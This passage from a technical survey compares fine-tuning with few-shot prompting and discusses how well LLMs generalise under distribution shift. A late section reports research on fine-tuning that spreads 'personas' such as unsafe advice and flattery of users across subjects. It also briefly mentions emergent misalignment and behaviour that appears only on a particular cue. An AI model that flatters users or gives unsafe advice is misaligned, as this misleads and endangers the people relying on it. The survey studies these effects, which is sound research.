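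### Sixteen examples in the prompt or in the weights

Mosbach and colleagues used seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pretrained on the same text. They drew 16 labelled examples from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller NLI collection, and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them for 40 passes. They did this with ten different draws. The OOD test was the part of HANS in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, where guessing scores 50%. With both methods, the model answered "Yes" or "No" through its pretrained output layer, so fine-tuning did not add a randomly initialized head.

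Their results can reproduce the old finding if the models differ in size. On HANS, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 350-million-parameter model by 9 points with RTE examples and by 7 points with MNLI examples. The result changes when both methods use the same model. The table shows the fine-tuned model's average score on HANS minus the prompted model's, in percentage points. The columns differ in the training set and in how the researchers chose a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training. They kept either the checkpoint with the best in-distribution (ID) score or the one with the best score on HANS itself.

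| OPT model, number of weights | RTE, best ID checkpoint | RTE, best HANS checkpoint | MNLI, best ID checkpoint | MNLI, best HANS checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Fine-tuning was therefore at least roughly as good as prompting at every size, and much better at middle sizes. But prompted models with up to 6.7 billion weights stayed near 50% on HANS, so the comparison at those sizes was with a method that barely worked. The 30-billion-weight model was the first that could use its examples well, and at that size fine-tuning's lead disappeared when the checkpoint was chosen in the ordinary way.

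Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beat prompting with the largest model on both ID and OOD data. For HANS, that result depends on using HANS to choose the checkpoint. On MNLI, the prompted 30-billion-weight model scored about 6 points higher than the fine-tuned one when they chose the checkpoint by ID score. For the runs with 16 examples, it is fairer to say that the two methods were about equal at 30 billion weights.

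A second family of models gave similar results. With Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion weights, trained on RTE examples and chosen by ID score, fine-tuning's lead over prompting on HANS ranged from 0 to 8 points. But both methods mostly failed on QQP, where the prompted 30-billion-weight model averaged 42.0%, well below the 63.2% it could have scored by always giving the more common answer. The evidence against prompting's supposed advantage is therefore narrow, coming from only two NLI training sets and one challenge set.

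### Luck in the examples and the choice of checkpoint

Scores also differed greatly between runs. With MNLI examples, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on HANS, but its best run scored 72.3%, and only four of the ten runs generalised well. The runs differed only in which 16 examples the model received. Fine-tuned models varied widely for the same reason, so a researcher who ran each method once could easily have found either one ahead.

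Fine-tuning results also depend on which checkpoint is used, because a model's OOD score can rise and fall during training while its ID score hardly moves. In some runs of the 13-billion-parameter model, the HANS score changed sharply after about 75 steps, which suggests that the model had switched from one rule to another. When Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by ID score, only the largest models did well on HANS. When they chose by HANS score, the 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on RTE did at least as well on HANS as on RTE in seven of ten runs, so choosing by ID score had missed good checkpoints.

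A small amount of OOD data can be enough to rank checkpoints. Scores on 50 randomly chosen HANS problems ranked the checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter model almost as the full test did, with a correlation of 0.99. A score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to separate two similar checkpoints. Fifty problems were enough here because the checkpoints within a run differed by much more than that. For the hotel firm, 50 labelled tweets might be enough to choose when to stop training on reviews, but the firm would need other tweets to measure the chosen model fairly.

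More training examples also helped the larger fine-tuned models on HANS. The smallest ones improved on in-distribution data but still did poorly on HANS, as one would expect if they had learned the shortcut more thoroughly. Mosbach and colleagues could not likewise add more examples to the prompts, because OPT can process only 2,048 tokens at once and 32 RTE examples already exceed that. Current models accept much longer prompts, so this limit does not apply to prompting in general.

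In the same experiments, fine-tuning through the existing output layer worked better than adding a new random one. That fits Kumar and colleagues' theory that fine-tuning does more damage when the starting output layer is further from a good one. LoRA and full fine-tuning scored about the same.

### Strings of digits from an invented grammar

Even a matched comparison on MNLI may be unreliable, because the dataset dates from 2018 and a newer model's pretraining data may include its problems. If so, the examples in a prompt might only help the model retrieve memorised answers. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by using formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules.

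One of their languages uses the digits 1 to 9. Its lowest rules build three kinds of block:

- the first is 31 or 123;
- the second is 65 or 645;
- the third is 987 or 87.

Higher rules put the blocks in certain orders and join the results into longer strings. One of these rules allows the order second, third, first, so 658731 can be part of a legal string. The model cannot have learned the grammar in pretraining, because the researchers made it up. The model only has to continue a list of strings, so it needs no instruction whose wording could affect the results. The researchers can also change the language by a known amount, one rule at a time.

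Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned each for up to 50 passes over the training strings and kept its best pass. For prompting, they put the same strings in the prompt. They also tried repeating the list up to 16 times, but this made prompting worse.

Their measure asks whether the model can tell legal strings from near misses. They take legal strings and alter one digit, by adding, removing or replacing it, so that each result breaks the grammar. Then they compare the losses:

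AUC = probability that a random legal string has a lower loss than a random illegal one

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two legal strings have losses of 1.0 and 1.2 and two illegal strings have losses of 1.1 and 1.5, the legal string has the lower loss in three of the four legal-illegal pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The loss on legal strings alone would be misleading, because it also falls when a model has learned only that the strings consist of digits in roughly the right pattern.

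On new strings from the training language, fine-tuning beat prompting in most models. Every model reached an AUC above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. Prompting results varied widely by model. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78, OPT 0.64, Pythia 0.61 and Llama 3 0.59. In Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, prompting came close to fine-tuning.

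The earlier experiments by Mosbach and colleagues used OPT and Pythia, which are among the weaker model families at learning from a prompt, at least on this task. Their results may therefore overstate how much better fine-tuning works than prompting in other models. However, newer models are not always better at learning from a prompt, since Llama 2 did much better than Llama 3.

For the OOD test, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules, for example replacing the block 123 with 132, without retraining the models. Fine-tuning lost its ID advantage, and the two methods did about equally well. Both did well only on the language with a single change.

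The test uses an unusual kind of shift that resembles concept shift. A model that has learned the first language perfectly should treat 132 as an error, but 132 is correct in the changed language, and the training strings give no indication of which rules will change. A tie on this test is therefore little evidence about covariate shift, such as moving from reviews to tweets, where the rule stays the same.

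That may explain why Ghosh and colleagues got a different result when they returned to MNLI. They trained on some genres of text and tested on others, and fine-tuning beat few-shot prompting on both. They take this to mean that ID and OOD are hard to separate in natural datasets, and they suspect that Qwen2.5-7B had been pretrained on MNLI. But a simpler explanation also fits. The definition of entailment is the same in every genre, so what a model learned about the task in one genre could still help in another.

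Artificial languages also don't exclude all prior knowledge, because prompting still depends on how familiar the symbols are from pretraining. When the researchers kept a grammar but replaced its digits with word-pieces that barely occur in pretraining data, prompting performed much worse, while fine-tuning performance changed little.

### Why prompting still wins on reversals

Lampinen and colleagues also used the same model and documents for both methods, and found that prompting was far better than fine-tuning at reversing facts about invented celebrities. A difference in model size therefore cannot explain their result. The results differ because the tests require different things.

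For NLI, a model has already learned a good deal about what sentences mean during pretraining. The sixteen examples mainly have to show it which judgement to make, and it makes the same kind of judgement on every new problem. The invented grammar is new to the model, but the test still resembles the training because the model predicts the next digit of a string in both. The celebrity facts are also new, and the questions use them in a direction that the training examples never did. When a fact is in the prompt, a model can use it in either direction.

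How few-shot prompting compares with fine-tuning depends partly on whether the task requires new facts or skills the model already has, and partly on whether the model must use what it learned in the way it was taught or in some other way. The hotel firm's classifier is mostly a case where the two methods perform similarly.

### How prompting fails under shift

Prompting a model without changing its weights doesn't remove the OOD gap. With MNLI examples in the prompt, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model fell from 71.4% on MNLI to 56.7% on HANS, a gap of 14.7 points. With RTE examples the gap was 1.2 points. Examples from a different source than the test data can therefore mislead a prompted model, or at least fail to help it, and the size of the effect depends on the source.

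The prompt's wording also affects results. Mosbach and colleagues tried three prompt layouts, two of which spelled out the question and the permitted answers. On the NLI tasks, only the largest OPT model benefited from these two. With Pythia, ID scores rose with model size under one of them, but HANS scores did not, so ID scores could have been a poor guide to choosing a layout. Adding examples did not reliably help, and earlier work had shown that their order could change the answer. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained to follow instructions also did worse when familiar instructions were phrased in unfamiliar ways.

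Few-shot prompting has a more basic limit on tasks unlike anything in pretraining. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to predict the value of a mathematical function from examples in the prompt. They trained one model only on linear functions, one only on quadratic functions and one only on small neural networks. Each did well on new functions of the kind it was trained on. When the examples came from another kind of function, each model came to behave like the function of its training kind that best fit those examples.

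In one dimension, suppose a model knows only lines through the origin, y = wx, and its prompt contains four points from y = x²: (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The best-fitting slope is

w = Σxy / Σx² = (−8 − 1 + 1 + 8) / 10 = 0

so the model answers 0 for every input. At x = 3 the right answer is 9. More points from both sides of the curve would not help, because no line fits it.

Wang and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B. In one task, the model had to do something ordinary, such as give the opposite of a word, but write the answer backwards. For "hot", the correct answer would be "dloc", but the model tended to reverse the word it was given and write "toh". Both tasks are unusual, but reversing a given word is probably more common in pretraining text.

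In a harder test, Llama had to work out from examples an arbitrary mathematical rule that assigned words to ten labels. It scored close to 10%, the same as guessing. It did much better when the same ten word-label pairs kept recurring, so it could look up the answer earlier in the prompt. The test was severe because the rule acted on Llama's internal word vectors, which have 4,096 entries each. A GPT-2 model trained on this kind of task did learn to solve it, which suggests that Llama struggled partly because the task was new to it.

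These results limit Pan and colleagues' finding that large models can learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. A model can learn that "0" means a complaint because it can already recognise complaints. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model finds an example similar to the new case and copies its label. In their small models, this worked with labels never used in training, provided training included enough different labels. It failed when the labels followed an unfamiliar kind of rule, even though the right label was in the prompt.

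Small models trained on a few kinds of function are a poor guide to which tasks are unfamiliar to a model pretrained on much of the web. Wang and colleagues also found that a model trained on several kinds tends to use the one with the lowest error in the current context, so broader pretraining should leave fewer tasks without a close match. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports that models pretrained on only part of a range of tasks can sometimes generalise to the rest. It also notes that pretraining on many similar tasks may produce a specialised solution that works only on those kinds of task.

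### Training on the examples in the prompt

The two methods can be combined. In test-time training, a developer briefly changes the weights for the case at hand, then restores them. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, did this with the few examples that would otherwise only go in the prompt:

1. Hold out one example, put the others in a prompt, and ask for the held-out answer. Repeat this for each example and in different orders. Four examples give 4 × 6 = 24 such exercises.
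2. If the task allows it, add altered copies. A puzzle made of coloured squares can be rotated, flipped or recoloured without changing its logic.
3. Train a small LoRA adapter on these exercises for a few steps.
4. Answer the real question with the adapter in place and all the examples in the prompt, then discard the adapter.

In each puzzle of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees two to seven pairs of grids and must apply the hidden rule linking each pair to a new grid. On 80 of these puzzles, test-time training let a Llama model with 1 billion weights solve about six times as many as it had with prompting alone. The model had already been fine-tuned on other puzzles of this kind, so the gain came on top of ordinary fine-tuning.

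The model solved 38% fewer puzzles when trained on the bare pairs, without the other examples in the prompt, than with the full method. It solved 55% fewer when the training left out the rotated and recoloured copies. The first result suggests that the model both stored the examples and learned how to use them.

A model with 8 billion weights solved 53.0% of the 400 public validation puzzles with this method. Later models score far higher, but the comparison within one model still shows that a few training steps can improve results beyond what the same examples achieve in a prompt.

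The gain was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult and mostly verbal tasks. Accuracy was 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with ten in the prompt and 57.8% when the model was also trained on those ten. Some tasks with strict structural rules, such as closing brackets correctly, improved by 20 to 50 points, so many others must have improved little. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) proves that a single training step can help, but only for a simplified transformer with one layer.

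Changing a model's weights for one question can take less computation than processing a very long prompt. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) points out that attention computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, while training computation grows in proportion to the number of examples. Going from 20 reviews to 2,000 multiplies the training computation by 100 and the attention computation by up to 10,000. With only a few examples, prompting usually takes less computation.

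The hotel firm's queries all share the same task and examples, so it could train the adapter once and keep it. The method would then become few-shot fine-tuning with examples left in the prompt. Test-time training is more useful for a service whose users each bring a different task.

### Prompting first and fine-tuning later

The other combination uses the two methods at different times. In *LLMs for Now, Fine-Tuning for Later*, an ACL workshop paper, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied legal and biomedical tasks in which experts gradually label more examples. They used active learning, where a program picks the cases that would be most useful to label next, and fine-tuned a compact model on the growing set. On five datasets, the large prompted model was better at the start and just after the data shifted, but the compact model overtook it as labels accumulated.

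They therefore propose running both, with an automatic switch that sends each case to whichever model is currently doing better. In tests with simulated drift on two mental-health datasets, the switch chose correctly 96–98% of the time, and the combined system beat either model alone. Real drift may be harder to detect than drift that researchers introduce at a known point. A firm that has stopped labelling new cases would also have little evidence of which model is doing better.

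*Human Still Wins over LLM* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, indicates roughly how many labels the compact model needs. The researchers fine-tuned T5-base, which has 220 million weights, adding 16 labelled examples per round. T5 soon beat GPT-3.5 on four specialised datasets, and with several hundred labels it roughly matched GPT-4 on most of them. Both GPT models had at most ten examples in the prompt. On a dataset for detecting potentially unfair contract terms, where about 90% of the clauses were harmless, T5 labelled every clause harmless until around the twentieth round, or 320 labels.

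This comparison sets a small fine-tuned model against a large prompted one, as did the papers that Mosbach and colleagues criticised, but its purpose is to help a firm choose between two products, which don't need to be the same size. It tested 2023 models on new cases from the same source as the labelled examples. The result shows how quickly fine-tuning can become worthwhile when the data source stays the same, but not how well the small model would do on data from a different source.

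### Which method suits which case

With 10 to 20 labels, the choice of examples can matter more than the choice of method. The firm would do well to start with a prompt, try several sets of examples, and compare them on labelled texts kept out of the prompt. Once it has several hundred labels, fine-tuning becomes more attractive, and training on both reviews and tweets would be safer than training on reviews alone.

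If the shift is likely to change the right answers, as when the firm changes what counts as a complaint, the firm can edit a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model needs new labels. If only the style of the texts will change, the matched tests give no general reason to prefer prompting. A few dozen labelled examples of the new style would help the firm more than a rule about which method is robust, because it can use them to compare prompts and checkpoints.

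New facts that customers may ask about in many different ways belong in the prompt, or in a store that a program can search. A familiar judgement, such as whether a message is praise or complaint, can be taught by either prompting or fine-tuning. For an arbitrary system of codes, a few examples in the prompt may be enough if each code stands for a distinction the model already makes, but fine-tuning on many examples is probably better if the codes follow an unfamiliar rule.

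Fine-tuning also gains as the number of queries grows. Suppose the firm has 200 labelled reviews of 100 word-pieces each and trains for three passes, which makes 60,000 word-pieces. Training on a word-piece takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so the total equals reading about 180,000. A prompt with 20 of those reviews adds 2,000 word-pieces to every query, and the training has paid for itself after

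180,000 / 2,000 = 90 queries

Saving the processed prompt between queries would raise that number, as would counting the staff time needed to train and test the model. At 10,000 texts a day, the firm would still soon recover the cost. It probably would not for a task that comes up a few times a month. One prompted model could also handle many such tasks without a separate set of trained weights for each.

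## Does success on one shifted test set predict success on another?

The hotel firm can label a few hundred tweets and test its classifier on them. Next year it may also need to classify emails, forum posts or transcripts of phone calls, which it cannot label now because they don't exist yet. It wants to know whether a good score on tweets makes a good score on these other texts likely. In 2021, experiments with image models suggested that the firm might not need the tweets, because the score on held-out reviews might be enough to predict the others.

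### When OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data against its accuracy on shifted data. They converted both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the normal-curve scale that Mukherjee and colleagues later applied to unsafe advice. For many shifts, the points then lay close to a straight line:

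Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

One shifted set was CIFAR-10.1, a close reproduction of CIFAR-10, an older collection of photographs. A line relating accuracy on the two sets explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models. Neural networks and much simpler methods lay on the same line. Longer training, different settings or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

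*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a = 0.842 and b = −0.216 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. A model that scores 84.1% on CIFAR-10 should therefore score about 73.4% on CIFAR-10.1, and one that scores 97.7% should score about 92.9%. The OOD gap is 10.7 points for the first model and 4.8 for the second, but both are on the same line, so neither is unusually robust for its accuracy.

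Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified problem. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). A shift then multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy is

Φ( (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖) )

When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so the term with Δ is close to zero, leaving a line with slope α/γ. The argument fails if someone chooses Δ with the classifier in mind. HANS, which McCoy and colleagues designed to expose the word-overlap shortcut, is much closer to that case than a second collection of ordinary photographs is.

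### Distance above the line

If accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, a high OOD score doesn't show that a training method made a model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, subtract the part that accuracy explains:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy

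Suppose one model scores 80% on in-distribution (ID) data and 75% on shifted data, while another scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with those ID scores get 70% and 82% on the shifted data, the first model's effective robustness is 5 points and the second's is −6, even though the second scores higher on the shifted data.

A firm choosing between these two models for the shifted data should still slightly prefer the second. Effective robustness is more useful for judging a training method, but it can mislead there too. Taori and colleagues tested image models trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. These models averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test with neighbouring video frames. But among models with the common ResNet-50 design, this training lowered the score on the same test by an average of 8.5 points.

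### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Fitting the line requires labelled OOD data, which the firm may not have. Baek and colleagues found that they could often fit it from the answers of several neural networks, without knowing which answers were right:

1. Train several models on the same task.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two models give the same answer on ID data and on OOD data.
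3. Convert these rates with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line through them.
4. Apply the slope and intercept of that line to each model's ID accuracy.

Suppose two copies of the review classifier agree on 84.1% of reviews and 57.9% of tweets, and two better-trained copies agree on 97.7% and 75.8%. The converted rates are 1.0 and 0.2 for the first pair and 2.0 and 0.7 for the second, so the line through them has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.3. The classifier's 95% accuracy on reviews converts to 1.645, and 0.5 × 1.645 − 0.3 = 0.52, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 70% on tweets.

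The estimates of Baek and colleagues were within about two percentage points of the true accuracy, on average, when agreement followed a line. Accuracy didn't follow a line when agreement didn't, so the firm can check agreement to decide whether to trust the method before it labels anything.

Estimating OOD performance from how often models agree takes more care with fine-tuned language models, because copies of one base model may share a shortcut, which makes the estimate far too high. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared ways of making the copies differ. When they changed only the order or choice of training examples, the copies agreed too often on OOD data. Starting each copy from a different random output layer worked better. On questions about Reddit posts, the estimates were off by an average of 3.5%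 of the true score with random output layers and 9.6% with reordered data.

That remedy is awkward for a model that answers through its existing output layer. The firm could instead fine-tune several base models, as Saxena and colleagues did with models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families. The models' accuracies fell on one line, and the estimates for models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI were within about 3% of the true score. These are the best language results for the hopeful claim. But for natural language inference (NLI), the only shifted tests were SNLI and a second part of MNLI, and neither was built to expose a shortcut.

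### Where the line breaks

Even with images, accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested them on samples from another. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to photographs also weakened the fit between accuracy on the original and altered images, to an R² of 0.44. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

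*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels, combined with nuisance features that carry no information about the right answer, can make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. The paper also proves a lower bound on a linear classifier's OOD error under such conditions.

A simple case suggests how this could happen. Suppose a few hotel reviews have the wrong label, and the model fits them by giving a weight of 0.5 to an irrelevant feature, such as the number of web links. In reviews that feature stays between −0.1 and 0.1, so it moves the model's score by at most 0.05. In tweets it may reach −3 and move the score by −1.5, enough to turn a score of 1 negative. If longer training improves the useful features but also raises the weight on this one, accuracy can rise on reviews and fall on tweets.

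Taori and colleagues measured the effective robustness of models trained with special methods or extra data. The correlation between effective robustness on artificially damaged photographs and on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, was only 0.24. The correlation between ImageNetV2 and images altered to fool the model was −0.05. Robustness to one kind of shift therefore did little to predict robustness to another, at least for image models of that period.

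### Eight collections of inference problems

Boglioni and colleagues asked the same question about language models. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 with LoRA on small samples of SNLI or MNLI. The prompt contained the premise, the hypothesis and the question "Yes or No?", so the models answered through their pretrained output layer. The researchers removed problems labelled "neutral" because datasets differ in how they use that label.

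Each model was tested on the seven collections it had not trained on. One of them, WNLI, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. HANS, PAWS and ANLI were designed to be hard. For ANLI, people wrote problems over several rounds to fool existing models. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest models after training on 128 examples, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would score about 50%.

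| Test set | OPT 30B, trained on SNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on SNLI | OPT 30B, trained on MNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 96.1 (ID) | 98.0 (ID) | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 | 89.0 (ID) | 87.4 (ID) |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 | 50.7 | 68.2 |
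| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 | 48.6 | 66.9 |

The same SNLI-trained OPT checkpoints would seem to generalise well if tested only on MNLI, but to have learned nothing useful if tested only on PAWS. Which model looks better also depends on the test set. OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 to 21 points on SciTail, OLMo2 leads by 18 to 22 on WNLI, and the two are nearly equal on RTE.

More training data also helped on one test set but not on another. When the training set for OPT 30B grew from 64 to 128 SNLI problems, its average on MNLI rose from 78.8% to 86.0%, while its average on HANS fell from 64.7% to 58.8%. Results varied by several points between runs, so the fall on HANS may be chance, but HANS clearly did not show a gain like the one on MNLI.

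### Removing the effect of ID performance

These averages mix any relationship between the abilities the OOD sets measure with the effect of how well a model has learned the task. A model that has learned the task better will tend to do better on several OOD sets, which can make the sets look related even if they measure different abilities. Kaiser Sun and colleagues (2023) earlier compared OOD test sets by ranking whole models and did not separate these effects. Boglioni and colleagues instead follow one model through fine-tuning and use a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together after removing what a third explains.

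The study measures the in-distribution (ID) score and the score on every out-of-distribution (OOD) set at each of many checkpoints. For each OOD set, it fits a curve that predicts the OOD score from the ID score. The residual is the actual OOD score minus the predicted one. It resembles effective robustness, but the baseline comes from the model's own checkpoints. The study then correlates the residuals for one OOD set with those for another.

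The following example is invented and uses straight lines for the predictions.

| Checkpoint | ID score | Score on A | Predicted | Residual | Score on B | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 49 | 52 | −3 |
| 2 | 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 65 | 60 | +5 |
| 3 | 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 67 | 68 | −1 |
| 4 | 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 75 | 76 | −1 |

The scores on A and B rise together, and their ordinary correlation is 0.82. The partial correlation is

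(2·(−3) + (−2)·5 + (−2)·(−1) + 2·(−1)) / √(16 · 36) = −16/24 = −0.67

where 16 and 36 are the sums of the squared residuals. In this run, a checkpoint that is better on A than its ID score suggests tends to be worse than expected on B. Someone who chose checkpoints by their score on A could end up with a poor one for B.

Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in the real partial correlations. Some pairs of test sets had a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not grow stronger in larger models, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI made no consistent difference. So they could not sort the test sets into groups in which one test set could represent the rest.

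Part of this disorder may be noise. Each correlation rests on three training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints in a run are nearly the same model, so there are fewer independent data points than checkpoints. OPT's OOD scores also swung widely during training, as in the experiments of Mosbach and colleagues, while OLMo2's were steadier. Random errors in the scores could make a real correlation look weaker or flip the sign of a weak one. The results are strong evidence against relying on one test set, but they do not show that the abilities these tests measure are unrelated.

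They also cover only one task. Boglioni and colleagues say other tasks lack enough dedicated OOD test sets. It is unknown whether models with more than 32 billion weights would show more regular correlations.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

A model's scores on two test sets can also differ because it has already been trained on one of them. All eight NLI collections were public before OPT's release in 2022. If the pretraining text included the problems and answers from MNLI but not from PAWS, a model could do well on MNLI from memory and fail on PAWS, even if it would have failed on both without the memorized answers.

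Leaked answers can also distort the comparison with the base model. Suppose the base model has memorized the answers to some test tweets, and fine-tuning on reviews makes it forget them. Its score on those tweets falls, which looks like negative transfer, even though the fine-tuned model may classify new tweets as well as the base model did.

The most direct way to check whether the test problems appeared in pretraining is to search the pretraining text for them. This requires access to the text and an index of it. OLMo2's pretraining data is public, but Boglioni and colleagues still found the search harder than they expected, because most tools depend on enormous indexes. A search for exact wording also misses paraphrases and translations.

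Other checks need only the model. In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2024), a researcher gives the model the dataset's name and the beginning of a test problem, then checks whether it reproduces the rest. Min-K%++ (2025) examines the words in a passage that are least likely according to the model. A new passage usually contains some unlikely words, so a passage without any may have been in the training data. This method would be hard to apply to HANS, whose template sentences are so plain that a model could assign their words high probability without having trained on them.

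Boglioni and colleagues used these two methods in their checks, which were mostly inconclusive, so the models may still have been partly exposed to the test data. For the hotel firm, the easiest protection is to collect test texts written after the base model's release and keep them private.

### Predicting how far a persona spreads

Mukherjee and colleagues found more regularity in a different kind of generalisation. They studied personas, their term for consistent patterns of behaviour such as giving unsafe advice or flattering the user. Training on one subject can spread a persona to others, as described in the discussion of emergent misalignment. The rates of the behaviour on two subjects lie close to a line after conversion with Φ⁻¹. The line would be useful in practice if, once fitted on some models, it predicted the behaviour of a new one.

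To test this, they took 18 pairs of training and test subjects, such as medicine and home repairs. For each pair, they fitted the line on four of their five models and used it to predict the fifth model's OOD rate from its ID rate alone. They scored the predictions with R², which falls below 0 when the predictions are less accurate than always guessing the fifth model's average OOD rate.

| Persona | Tests | Median R² | Tests with R² below 0 | Median typical error |
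|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | 50 | 0.67 | 7 | 10.1 points |
| Flattery | 40 | 0.94 | 0 | 9.9 points |

With a typical error of 10 points, the true unsafe rate could easily be 26% or 46% when the prediction is 36%. Developers could use such a prediction to spot a serious problem, but not to certify that a model is safe. The worst prediction was for OLMo-3-7B trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, where R² was −6.81. The model's rate of unsafe cooking advice hardly varied between runs, so even a moderate error of 14.3 points made R² very low.

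The prediction also assumes that the new model is trained in the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs that had nearly equal ID rates but differed in whether training changed the first three layers or the last three. When both runs gave unsafe advice on the training subject at least half the time, the run that changed the last layers had the lower OOD rate in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points.

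The rates depend heavily on which judge is used. Of the same 547,156 answers, the main judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, classified 25.4% as unsafe, while a stricter scoring method based on GPT-4o classified 4.3% as unsafe. Both sets of ratings still gave roughly straight lines with similar slopes, so the relationship does not appear to be an artefact of one judge. But a developer has to use the same judge when fitting the line and when applying it. The listed settings include only one random seed, so it is unclear how much results vary between otherwise identical runs.

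These results are compatible with those of Boglioni and colleagues because the two papers measure different things. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some models learned almost none of the behaviour and others learned it thoroughly. How much each model learned on the training subject explained most of the differences between models on other subjects. Boglioni and colleagues removed the differences explained by performance on the training subject and studied what remained. A developer can therefore often predict that a model that gives more unsafe medical advice will also give more unsafe advice on home repairs, without knowing whether a model that is safer on home repairs than its medical advice suggests will also be safer than expected on cooking.

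Fitting the line also requires labelled results from the OOD subject. A line for ordinary cooking questions does not predict behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue, as it did in the models of Dubiński and colleagues.

### What a sound test reports

A developer who claims that a fine-tuned model generalises should name several different kinds of shift and report a score for each, because averaging the scores would hide the failures. The hotel firm could use tweets, reviews from a later year, and a set of short complaints and long praise on which the length shortcut fails.

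The base model's score should appear beside each result, and its prompt should be worded just as carefully. Boglioni and colleagues compare their fine-tuned models with chance, so readers cannot tell from their tables whether training on SNLI reduced OPT's ability on PAWS or OPT never had any. The firm would protect the base model's ability in the first case and choose another base model in the second.

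Several random seeds are necessary because a single run can be far from typical. OLMo2 32B, trained on 128 MNLI problems, scored 81.8 ± 24.8 on SNLI over three runs. If the second number is a standard deviation, the standard error of the average is about 14 points, which is too large to tell whether OLMo2 is better or worse than OPT, which scored 86.8. When each run also draws new training examples, the published results should say so, because the spread then includes variation from the choice of examples.

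The developer should also decide how to choose a checkpoint before looking at the test scores, and use the same checkpoint for every test set. Suppose a model's true OOD accuracy stays at 60% throughout training, and the measured scores of 20 checkpoints vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 65.6% because of selection alone. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of texts and testing it on another avoids this inflation.

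## What the count of arXiv papers says about whether the problem is settled

How much researchers still write about the problem is an indirect sign of whether they consider it solved. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, tracked papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. It found that the share of language-model papers that discuss failures to generalise stayed close to 6% from 2022 to early 2025. Readers might take this flat trend to mean either that the problem is under control or that nobody is making progress.

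### How the survey counted papers

Kostikova and colleagues collected 245,835 papers dated from January 2022 to March 2025. Of these, 227,257 came from the arXiv categories for language, machine learning, artificial intelligence and computer vision. The other 18,578 came from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and from the main venues for language-processing research, most of them run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They call this second group the ACL dataset.

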